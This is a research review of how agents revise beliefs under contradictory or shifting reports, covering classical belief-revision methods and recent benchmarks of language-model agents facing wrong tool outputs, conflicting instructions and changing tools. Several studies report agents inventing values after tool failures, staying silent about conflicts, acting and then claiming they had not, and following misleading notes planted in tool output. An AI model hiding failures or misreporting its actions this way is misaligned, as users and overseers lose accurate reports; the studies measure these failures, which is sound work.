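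Delgrande and Jin propose that the agent treat a report of several facts as a set of separate facts, so that correcting one doesn't change the others. If a source keeps reversing one fact, the agent still keeps changing its belief about that fact, but it keeps its beliefs about the rest. The agent also has to know which facts are independent. If it is told that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and then that Alice did not, it should probably doubt that Bob went if the two are married.

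### Storing the report instead of the fact

The derivation no longer applies if the agent stores "the sensor reported 'open' at 12:01" instead of "the door is open". A report of "closed" at 12:02 does not contradict that sentence, so the agent can accept both and infer the door's state from the full record.

Boutilier and colleagues do this with degrees of surprise, which are whole numbers that are added where probabilities would be multiplied. Suppose a correct report has a surprise of 0 and a wrong one a surprise of 1. After three reports of "open" and one of "closed", the total surprise is 1 if the door is open and 3 if it is closed, so the agent believes it is open. If the reports alternate and the agent starts with no opinion, it believes the first report, is undecided after the second, and so on. If it starts two points in favour of "closed", alternating reports never change its mind.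 The method is a coarse version of updating probabilities and requires only a rough estimate of how surprising each error would be.

Adding up surprise ignores the order of the reports, so the agent has to rank whole sequences to recognise a pattern such as strict alternation. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks the same person for their salary several times. The agent first believes that the salary is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and that people either exaggerate by $20,000 every time or exaggerate by $10,000 at first and by another $10,000 with each later answer. If the answers are $60,000 and then $70,000, it concludes that the salary is $50,000, which the person never reported. An agent could include a flapping sensor as one more pattern, but ranking every possible history soon takes too much work, while adding up surprise needs only one running total for each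 possible state of the world.

Adding a time to a fact, as in "the door was open at 12:01", lets an agent represent a real change without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an agent that knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If the agent is told that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine, but it should not conclude this if told that somebody has since put a book there. However, an agent that accepts every timed fact as true will also treat every false change in the reports as a real movement of the door.

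### Rejecting a report or tolerating the contradiction

An agent can also refuse to believe a report. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) studies agents that accept only reports from a set they consider credible. This works best against values that are implausible in themselves, like the 50.6-degree angle of attack on Qantas flight 72. An alternating source usually sends two plausible values. If the agent finds both credible, it still changes its belief with each report, and if it finds only "closed" credible, it keeps believing the door is closed even after it opens.

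In the basic version, a rejected report changes nothing, so the hundredth report of "open" has no more effect than the first. Under a rule by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, each report makes its claim more plausible even if the agent does not believe it yet, so repeated reports can eventually persuade the agent. If reports of "open" and "closed" shift the ranking equally, alternating reports cancel each other out.

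A third option is to keep both statements. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an agent that believed both "the door is open" and "the door is not open" would have to believe everything else too. Paraconsistent logics prevent this. In one developed by Nuel Belnap, the agent marks each statement as true, false, both or neither, according to what its sources have reported. After the first reversal it marks "the door is open" as both, and further reports don't change the mark. This keeps the agent's beliefs stable but doesn't help it choose an action. The agent can also draw fewer conclusions. From "the door or the window is open" and "the door is not open", it can no longer conclude that the window is open, because the statement about the door might be both true and false.

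An agent can also store contradictory statements for a while and resolve the contradictions later by removing the statements it values least. Coradeschi's *Reasoning with Unreliable Observations in the Features and Fluent Approach* postpones revision for some steps because each revision takes a lot of computation. If a source alternates, the delay also lets the agent deal with several reversals at once.

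In the table below, the agent begins with an earlier report that the door is closed. The sensor's reports then alternate between open and closed. Just before the fifth report, the door opens and stays open.

| Report | Agent accepts every report | Agent adds up surprise, starting two points towards "closed" | Agent rejects "open" as not credible | Agent uses Belnap's logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
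| 1. open | open | closed | closed | both |
| 2. closed | closed | closed | closed | both |
| 3. open | open | closed | closed | both |
| 4. closed | closed | closed | closed | both |
| 5. open | open | closed | closed | both |
| 6. open | open | undecided | closed | both |
| 7. open | open | open | closed | both |

Only the agent that adds up surprise ignores the false reversals and still notices the real one, two reports late.

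### Tracking what rests on each report

The agent also has to decide which conclusions drawn from the door's state to keep. Jon Doyle developed truth maintenance systems for this in 1979. They store each conclusion with the reasons for it. When a reason fails, the system withdraws the conclusion only if no other reason supports it.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why an agent's reasons for its beliefs matter when it revises them. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's two beliefs are independent, but Bob's second belief depends on his first, because he thinks she will vote with her party. When they learn that the party will not back the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

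When a source alternates between contradictory reports, a truth maintenance system withdraws or restores the conclusions that depend on it at each reversal and leaves the others unchanged. If the system marks withdrawn conclusions as out of use instead of deleting them, it can restore them without rederiving them. The agent still changes its beliefs at each reversal, so the system works best with a rule for when to believe the source.

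Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, applies the same idea to language-model agents whose users change their minds. For example, an agent has searched for hotels and filtered them by location and then by rating when the user asks to be near the airport instead. The rating requirement has not changed, but the list filtered by rating is out of date because it came from the old location. A model that judges each step separately can easily miss this. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that considers each step in isolation can always avoid both reusing stale results and redoing valid work.

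The remedy is to have the model classify the user's change once, and let an ordinary program work out which results depend on it. In a test on 188 artificial tasks, this method achieved all the possible savings with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the same models judged each step separately, they achieved 28%, 0% and 4% of those savings, respectively.

The method depends on a complete record of what each step used. If the record omits a dependency, the agent may keep a stale result. The agent can guard against this by assuming that any step whose record may be incomplete depends on everything, but then it redoes valid work. Withdrawing a conclusion also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

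### How language models revise their beliefs

A language model by itself has no explicit ranking or list of reasons to guide its revisions. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates. All seven usually accepted the new report and stayed consistent, but they changed beliefs that the report did not affect. Over repeated revisions, they kept information that a report had retracted and dropped beliefs that it had left intact.

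Two of the tested models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason at length. They handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. Some departures from the postulates may also be sensible, since a model that still believed the multiplier worked would violate C2.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether models can withdraw a reason without withdrawing the conclusion. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. The user then withdraws the chosen candidate's priority, so the answer should change only if another candidate has a higher score.

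Ten open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay. Writing out a short line of reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) had similarly found in *Belief Revision* that models good at updating often did worse when no update was due.

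In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed BeliefTrack, a test in which a program can calculate the correct beliefs after every message. The model has to find the hidden rule behind a set of number triples in one task, and the fault in a circuit with two resistors, R1 and R2, in the other. At each turn, it has to list every rule or fault that still fits the evidence. In one example, a current in the main circuit leaves four possible faults. A second reading, which shows no current through R1, reduces these to two, and a voltage across R1 leaves one.

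BeliefTrack counts three kinds of error. In a failed stay, the model changes its list of possibilities when new evidence only repeats what it already knew. In a failed update, it does not revise the list properly after a correction to earlier evidence. Such a correction may bring back a possibility that the model had ruled out. In a failed isolation, the model gives the right answer until somebody adds an irrelevant message, such as an appeal to authority. In a preliminary test of failed isolation on the number task, error rates were 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2.

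The main experiments used two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Xu and colleagues tried adding instructions to keep track of the valid evidence and recheck every possibility. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for how closely each list matched the correct one. The table shows the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Task and error | No help | Instructions | Trained on the other task | Trained on the same task |
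|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules, failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| Number rules, failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Number rules, failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 41.9% | 18.6% |
| Circuit, failed stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuit, failed update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuit, failed isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

The model fails a case if it makes the error in any of three attempts, so a failure rate of 47% could mean that it made the error in as few as 16% of attempts. Even so, the instructions made four of the six rates worse, while training improved all six, even on the task that the model had not practised. Training also made the model better at ignoring irrelevant messages, although the training data contained none. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed at least 97% of cases without help and at most 20% after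 training on the same task. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed for either model.

Park and colleagues also found that telling five of their models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning helped much more on tasks like those in the training data, but the benefit carried over to other tasks less reliably than in BeliefTrack.

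BeliefTrack gives the model one correction per run, labeled as such. A model that always follows such labels would satisfy Success, but with an alternating source it would change its belief at every reversal.

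## Language-model agents given one wrong or contradictory tool result

Wrong tool results rarely come with a warning. A database can return last month's price in the same format as today's, and an outdated web page can read as well as a current one. To handle such a result well, an agent has to notice the problem, work out which source to trust, and tell the user when the conflict matters.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) examines how agents behave after a single bad tool result. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run, they corrupted one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with genuine results from every later call. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

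The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. They did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong in 54.8% of the judged runs, which leaves only about a third with both a right answer and an acknowledgement. Recovery depended most on the choice of model, with GPT-4.1 recovering 94–98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71–78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written.

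The high recovery rate is weak evidence of good judgement by the agents, because the corrupted result came first and the genuine ones came later. An agent that always believed the latest report, as the Success postulate requires, would also have recovered. The researchers also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, so it could already find the answer or perhaps knew it from training.

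### Noticing a wrong value

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel-booking services, trading platforms and similar environments. In each faulty run, the test software caused one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. A separate model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

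| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Agent called the same tool three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

The timeout, the missing tool and the renamed parameter all produce an error message, and agents noticed all three equally well. Wrong values produce no error message, and agents noticed only 58.8% of them. That figure overstates detection, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. If they would have reported a problem that often regardless of the tool's result, they detected about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors.

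The measure in the third column covers only changes to the environment, and wrong values barely affected it. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and a wrong value lowered that by three percentage points. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, the measure doesn't count the error, because the account is still as it should be.

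In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), corrupted tool outputs did more damage than interference with the tool's name and description, the user's request, or the running of the tool, for example with a timeout. The benchmark tested seven models on 15,456 cases with 16 simulated tools.

The results disagree because the tasks differ. In ToolRobustBench, the agent succeeds only if its final result is right, so repeating a wrong value counts as a failure. Each case also contains a single episode of tool use, so no later result can correct the first. The agents in the HotpotQA study could look again, and most of them recovered. The effect of a wrong value therefore depends heavily on whether the agent has another source and whether it has to report the value.

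Agents may do worse when the tools are more realistic. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents with a real file system, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with faults, the agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs, depending on the agent, and gave a confident wrong answer in 6–26%. Typically, the agent accepted the bad data without trying again or mentioning a problem, and based its answer on it.

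### Whether reasoning helps

Kaynar and colleagues found that confident wrong answers became 8.3 percentage points more common when they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before acting. Kraishan's results seem to contradict this. He compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from three families, and the reasoning versions noticed faults less often:

| Family | Noticed, reasoning version | Noticed, ordinary version | Changed the next action, reasoning version | Changed the next action, ordinary version |
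|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% | 88.2% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% | 82.5% | 74.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% | 84.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |

The reasoning versions changed course more often, yet they recovered no more often. Only the Qwen3 differences are statistically solid within a single family.

Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning, while two of Kraishan's three pairs consist of separately trained models. Kraishan's measure also depends on what the agent wrote after the faulty result, so it counts an agent that spotted a fault and worked around it without saying so as not having noticed. Reasoning versions may work around faults silently more often, which would fit their greater readiness to change course.

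Kraishan told both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In *Tools Fail* (2024), however, short additions to the prompt did teach models to doubt a calculator that silently returned wrong sums. Kraishan points out that those models were judging a single output on request, whereas his had to spot the error in the middle of a longer task.

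Larger models may not solve the problem quickly. *When Tools Fail*, which tests agents on tasks with alternative tools, found that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance did.

### When the tool contradicts the model

An agent that notices a conflict still has to decide which source to trust. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate in which the model has to use a tool's value over its own memory. In each, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. In another 250 tasks, the model has the same tools but does not need them. The table shows results for six of the 19 models tested.

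| Model | Used the result correctly | Did not call the tool | Called it but ignored the result | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

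Every model except the two Llama models ignored the tool's result in at most 5.5% of tasks. In most failures, the model answered without calling the tool. The smaller Llama model called tools almost indiscriminately but ignored about 38% of the results.

The subject also mattered, with the typical model ignoring 12.2% of tool results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. These figures come from an automatic rule that sometimes mistakes a paraphrase for an ignored result. Soni suggests that models have plausible figures in memory for things like share prices, and that these compete with the tool's output.

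A model that accepted every tool result would do very well on these 750 tasks and badly on Kraishan's wrong values, so neither test alone can show whether a model relies on tools to the right degree. A model should usually accept a tool's share price, because the price has changed since the model was trained. It has more reason to keep its own answer when the evidence is in its input.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, studied an agent based on the model Qwen3-VL-30B that answered questions about images and could call tools to read text, find objects or estimate depth. The researchers made it choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The remaining calls did not change whether the answer was right.

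Another model checked a sample of calls against the images to test whether wrong tool outputs were the cause. In 309 cases the agent's answer had been right and the tool's output was wrong, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong answer. These are false switches in the strict sense, since the image had not changed. The rate is a rough estimate, because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of the calls.

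A controlled experiment produced a much larger effect. Researchers gave an agent a photograph of an object known to be there and inserted a report from an object detector. Given a report that the detector had found the object, the agent put the probability that the object was visible at 0.993 on average. Given a report that the detector had found nothing, the average was 0.142. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradict what it can see raised the lower figure only to 0.461.

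These figures give a rough idea of how far the agent trusted the detector. If a detector is right with probability q, whether or not the object is there, the odds rule used earlier for the door sensor gives

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 \approx \frac{0.993/0.007}{0.142/0.858} \approx 857,$$

which makes q about 0.97. The agent behaved as though the detector were right 97% of the time, or 92% with the sceptical instruction. The tools in the sample were far worse. At least 309 of the 802 outputs that could be checked were wrong, so they were right at most 61% of the time, if the checking model's verdicts are roughly correct.

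The 13.9% is probably lower than the collapse in the experiment would suggest because many wrong tool outputs don't bear directly on the question. A tool can misread a background sign without affecting the agent's answer, but the inserted report denied the thing the agent was asked about.

The researchers' remedy, ToolGate, is a small program that decides before each tool call whether the call is worth making. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and the amount of text processed to 64–69% of the original, with little change in accuracy. It has no access to the tool's output, so it can avoid some misleading results by preventing calls, but it cannot detect a wrong result.

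### Hints from users and from tools

Misleading information can also come from the user. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, compared the two sources in 197 multi-step tasks with 11 models trained to use tools. They suggested a plausible but wrong function, either in a sentence added to the user's request or in a note added to a tool's output. The user's sentence had a confident and a tentative version, while the tool's note looked like a system policy. The table shows how often the models called the suggested function.

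| Model | Confident user | Tentative user | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.5% | 26.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.0% | 26.2% | 40.1% |
| xLAM 2 70B | 38.6% | 29.6% | 22.3% |
| Watt Tool 70B | 47.5% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 36.3% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

On average, a confident user influenced the models more than a tool did, but the tool had more influence on the two larger Qwen3 models. The averages are not directly comparable, because the tool's notes appeared only at steps with many functions that change data, and the users' hints also appeared at other steps.

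Much of this behaviour did not show up in final scores. When a task succeeded both with and without the tool's note, the agent still called the unnecessary function in 14.5% of cases where it saw the note. When a task succeeded without the note but failed with it, the agent called the function in 57.1% of cases. In the other 43% of those failures, the agent had not followed the note, so the extra text may have disrupted it in some other way, or the run may have gone differently by chance.

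Differences between models seem to explain part of the variation between tests. Qwen models were among the least likely to ignore a tool in ToolFailBench, the larger ones followed tools more than they followed users here, and the agent that abandoned its own view of a photograph was also a Qwen model. In AGM-Bench, models from several families usually accepted a new report as well, so Qwen models may show a common tendency more strongly.

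### Conflicts that the agent cannot settle

When the available evidence does not favour either side, the agent should stop and ask. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is straightforward, and the other contains a single reason not to proceed. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the file's own details list its version as 2024 while the official registry lists it as 2025. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification in the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

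Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories for the 17 models tested. The table compares it with tool failure, another problem that appears only after the agent starts working.

| Model | Tool failure | Conflicting evidence | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
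| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.1% | 30.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 16.9% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 56% | 28% | 46% |

The models could usually do the work. In the conflicting-evidence category, their completion rate on straightforward tasks was 43 percentage points higher than their rate of stopping on tasks that called for stopping. In the three categories where the problem emerges during the work, 74% of failures occurred when the agent carried on after a tool had returned the decisive information.

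Under the strict scoring, an agent that writes the briefing and adds a warning about the two dates still fails, although many users would be content with such a briefing. Each category also has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Most of the models in these studies are older than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but they have not always done so in the past. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek series were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

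*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts in what an agent remembers about its user. Its benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases of three types. In one type (193 cases), the right choice depends on context the user has not mentioned, such as whether a message is for a colleague on site or a client. In another (227 cases), sources conflict and nobody has established which has authority. For example, a written policy requires individual insurance claims, while an unconfirmed verbal exception allows joint ones.

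In the other 121 cases, the user's behaviour oscillates. For example, a user adopts a strict sleep schedule, lets it slip, returns to it and drops it again. Each memory was accurate when the agent stored it, so there is no false memory to reject. The newest memory may also describe a phase that has already ended.

Yang and colleagues gave five models the relevant memories directly. Because no single answer was correct, they graded how the models handled the conflict. The models were better at recognising a conflict than at adjusting their advice to the uncertainty or asking the question that would settle it. When a separate memory system extracted the memories from earlier conversations, it often kept the facts but lost the context, time or source that explained why they differed. Without those details, an agent can't recognise the conflict, however well it reasons.

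Fixed rules, such as always choosing one kind of source or always answering cautiously, did not suit all three types. Yang and colleagues propose that the agent first identify what is unresolved, then choose whether to commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask a question, wait, or suggest a trial that the user can easily reverse. A reversible trial suits an oscillating habit because the user can undo a wrong choice, just as HeteroScale can remove servers on weak evidence when it can quickly restore them.

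### Instructions of equal rank

Agents increasingly combine stored user preferences with "skill files", in which developers describe how to do particular jobs. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested what happens when the two conflict and nothing determines which takes precedence. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to deploy an application, but a stored memory gives one server address and the skill file requires another. Pandey ran 52 scenarios on three open-weight models, 1,383 runs in total. The conflicts concerned facts, output formats, procedures or permissions.

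Which source a model followed depended on the model, the type of conflict and the order of the text. When Pandey moved the skill file closer to the user's request, all three models followed it more often in factual and procedural conflicts. If order made no difference, the probability of all six results moving the same way would be only 3%. Moving the file had the opposite effect in format conflicts, so the models did not simply follow whatever they had read last.

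The order in which a harness presents the memory and the skill file could therefore change which server it sends the application to. Telling the models which source takes precedence only partly solved this. When instructed to always follow the skill file over the memory, the two stronger models still failed to do so in 3–10% of runs. In factual and procedural conflicts, the smallest model followed the skill file less often with this instruction than without it.

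### Telling the user about the conflict

In 89% of Pandey's runs, the agent said nothing to the user about the contradiction. When it called a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. Some of this silence may come from the format, since agents often explain themselves only after a tool returns its result. But by then the agent in the deployment example would already have sent the application to one of the two servers.

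Agents in AgentAbstain were more open. Across all tasks where they should have stopped, they either stopped and explained why or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs. They held back without a clear refusal or question in 17.8% and went ahead without objecting in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then either claimed they hadn't or objected only afterwards. For example, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

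The difference in tasks probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies. AgentAbstain's tasks contain a reason to stop, while an agent in Pandey's scenarios can finish the job by following either instruction. The studies also used different models, and Pandey tested only three, all open-weight, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

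Failing to report a wrong or contradictory input does more harm in some cases than in others. If a HotpotQA agent reads a false page, then finds the right one and answers correctly, most users would not mind if it didn't mention the false page. But if a user has forbidden database changes without approval and a skill file requires such changes, the user needs to know that the agent had to choose between the two instructions. When an agent recovers from a tool error without reporting it, nobody learns that the tool needs repair.

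Common benchmarks for tool use give developers little reason to train agents to report problems with their tools. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), these benchmarks score the final answer, so an agent that invents a value after a tool fails gets the same score as one that reports the failure, or a higher score if the invented value happens to be right.

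## Language-model agents when tools or observations keep changing

An agent that receives one wrong result can often recover by looking again, as most of the HotpotQA agents did. If its tools keep changing, the second attempt may fail too, and a tool that works now may stop working later. After each failure the agent has to decide whether to repeat the call, try another tool or give up.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sort tool faults by how long they last. A permanent fault recurs until somebody repairs it, a transient one goes away without repair, and an intermittent one alternates between failing and working in bursts. They collected fault reports from open-source projects that connect tools to agents through MCP, a common standard, then injected a similar mix of faults into agents' tool calls. The average task score fell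 from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But 91.3% of the injected faults were permanent and only 8.0% intermittent, so the drop mostly reflects tools that stay broken. Intermittent faults are probably more common in practice than in this mix, because people tend to report the faults they can reproduce.

### A working tool that changes without warning

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people respond to a hidden change. A person works out from feedback how to sort a set of cards, and the experimenter then changes the rule without saying so. Somebody who keeps using the old rule shows lock-in. When language models took the test in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), more than half of their errors were of this kind.

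*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea to agents with tools. At each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft an email proposing it. The agent has three groups of five look-up tools (A, B and C). All 15 tools take the same inputs and differ only in name and description. One group works at a time, and the other two return a bare failure message.

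The group that works changes from A to B after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye copies the saved session and continues it in three branches, in which A works again, C works for the first time, or B keeps working. The first two branches split in the same way after turn 65.

| Turns 1–15 | Turns 16–40 | Turns 41–65 | Turns 66–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A, B or C |
| A | B | C | A, B or C |
| A | B | B | not continued |

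The three branches at turn 65 and the six at turn 90 give nine endpoints. Branches from the same session share their history up to the split, so any later difference between them comes from the change of tools or from chance. Ye ran the full tree 16 times for each of four models.

The accuracy measure starts with the share of the agent's look-up calls that go to the working group in each period after turn 15. If these shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, then

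$$\Phi = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K.$$

Because each share is at most 1, Φ never rises as a run gets longer, so models can be compared fairly only at the same endpoint. Extra calls also lower Φ. An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of 0.5 in each period, so its Φ is 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three, even though it may have found a meeting time at every turn. Ye therefore also reports how often the agent completed the task, which requires at least one call to the working group.

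The table shows both measures for the A-B-A-B schedule, and the completion rate for two shorter schedules. Completion rates are for the last period.

| Model | Accuracy, A-B-A-B | Completed, A-B-A-B | Completed, A-B-A | Completed, A-B-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.13 | 92% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.34 | 88% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.19 | 58% | 74% | 39% |

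On the A-B-A-B schedule, the two models with the lowest accuracy completed the most tasks.

All four models had higher completion rates when the working group changed back to one they had used before than when it changed to a new one. If the last change on that schedule was to C instead of B, completion fell to 69% for GPT-5.5, 44% for DeepSeek, 68% for MiMo and 23% for Gemini. The route to the last change mattered much less, as the agent's share of calls to B differed by at most 0.06 between schedules that reached the final B through A and those that reached it through C.

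### Committing to one group or calling several

Ye finds two patterns behind these figures. In the first, which Ye calls concentration, the agent commits to one group and keeps calling it after it stops working. DeepSeek often did this, so its average combines runs where nearly all its calls went to the working group with runs where almost none did. On the A-B-A-C schedule, 9 of its 16 runs had a share of 0.2 or less in the last period.

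In one run on the A-B-C schedule, DeepSeek chose group A at the start and never switched. At turn 41 it called two A tools, noted that they had failed, and took an afternoon slot from a tool for comparing time zones, although the user had asked for a morning slot. It then drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 turns without considering another group. Each time, the user received a plausible email with no sign that the look-up tools had been failing.

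In the second pattern, retention, the agent keeps calling the working group but also calls others. When C first became the working group, GPT-5.5 called all three groups in 51% of turns. It used the same combination of groups throughout a period only 9% of the time, so it did not settle into a routine as the other agents did. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in six runs. It failed to call the working group in only about 1% of turns after a change to C, and it returned to A more cleanly than GPT-5.5.

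Calling every group is a sensible precaution when the calls use few resources and only look something up. It would be bad practice with tools that send emails or make payments, because more than one call might succeed.

MiMo could have produced much the same results by always trying A first and then B, without tracking the changes. Its share of calls to the working group was about 0.8 when that group was A, 0.4 when it was B and 0.2 when it was C, on nearly every schedule. In a run that Ye prints, MiMo made two calls to A and one to B at every turn while B was working. When C took over, it made five calls to A and three to B but never tried C. A fixed order is enough to complete almost every task on the A-B-A-B schedule, though it wastes a few calls.

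Clearer error messages did not help much. Ye reran the A-B-C-A schedule with failed tools reporting that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but its accuracy only went from 0.06 to 0.05. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.36 with one kind of message and 0.34 with the other, over four runs each. The main patterns also appeared in a different harness, with four runs per model, so the first harness probably did not cause them.

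### Telling the agent to follow the latest result

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. It included the words "Let the most recent feedback decide every turn". The accuracy figures below are averages over the schedules, from 16 runs of each model without the instruction and eight with it.

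| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Turns that missed the working group after a change to C, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, 52% |

GPT-5.5 followed the rule almost perfectly. An agent that made one look-up call per turn and, after a failure, tried the other two groups in random order would waste one or two calls after each change. Its accuracy would average about 0.87 over the nine endpoints.

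However, the practical benefit was smaller than the jump in accuracy suggests. GPT-5.5 already completed 92% of turns on average without the instruction, so most of its gain came from dropping surplus calls, which the instruction explicitly discouraged. DeepSeek benefited more in practice, because it had often missed the working group altogether.

The two weakest models hardly improved, and MiMo missed C more often than before. Ye suggests that such models may need stronger prompts, outside control or further training. With only four models, the link between general ability and response to the prompt is tentative.

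The wording of tool descriptions also affected how widely the agents searched. In two other domains, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. On cloud-storage tasks, calling them rivals cut the number of groups GPT-5.5 used per turn from five to 1.15 and raised its accuracy from zero to 0.28. Gemini went from 3.47 groups to 1.23, but its accuracy rose only to 0.04 because it usually settled on a group that did not work.

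### Why the same rule can cause chasing

Ye's tools never fail by chance, so one failure proves that the working group has changed. Each group also keeps working for 15 or 25 turns at a time, so the agent has plenty of time to benefit from switching. Following the latest result is close to the best policy under those conditions.

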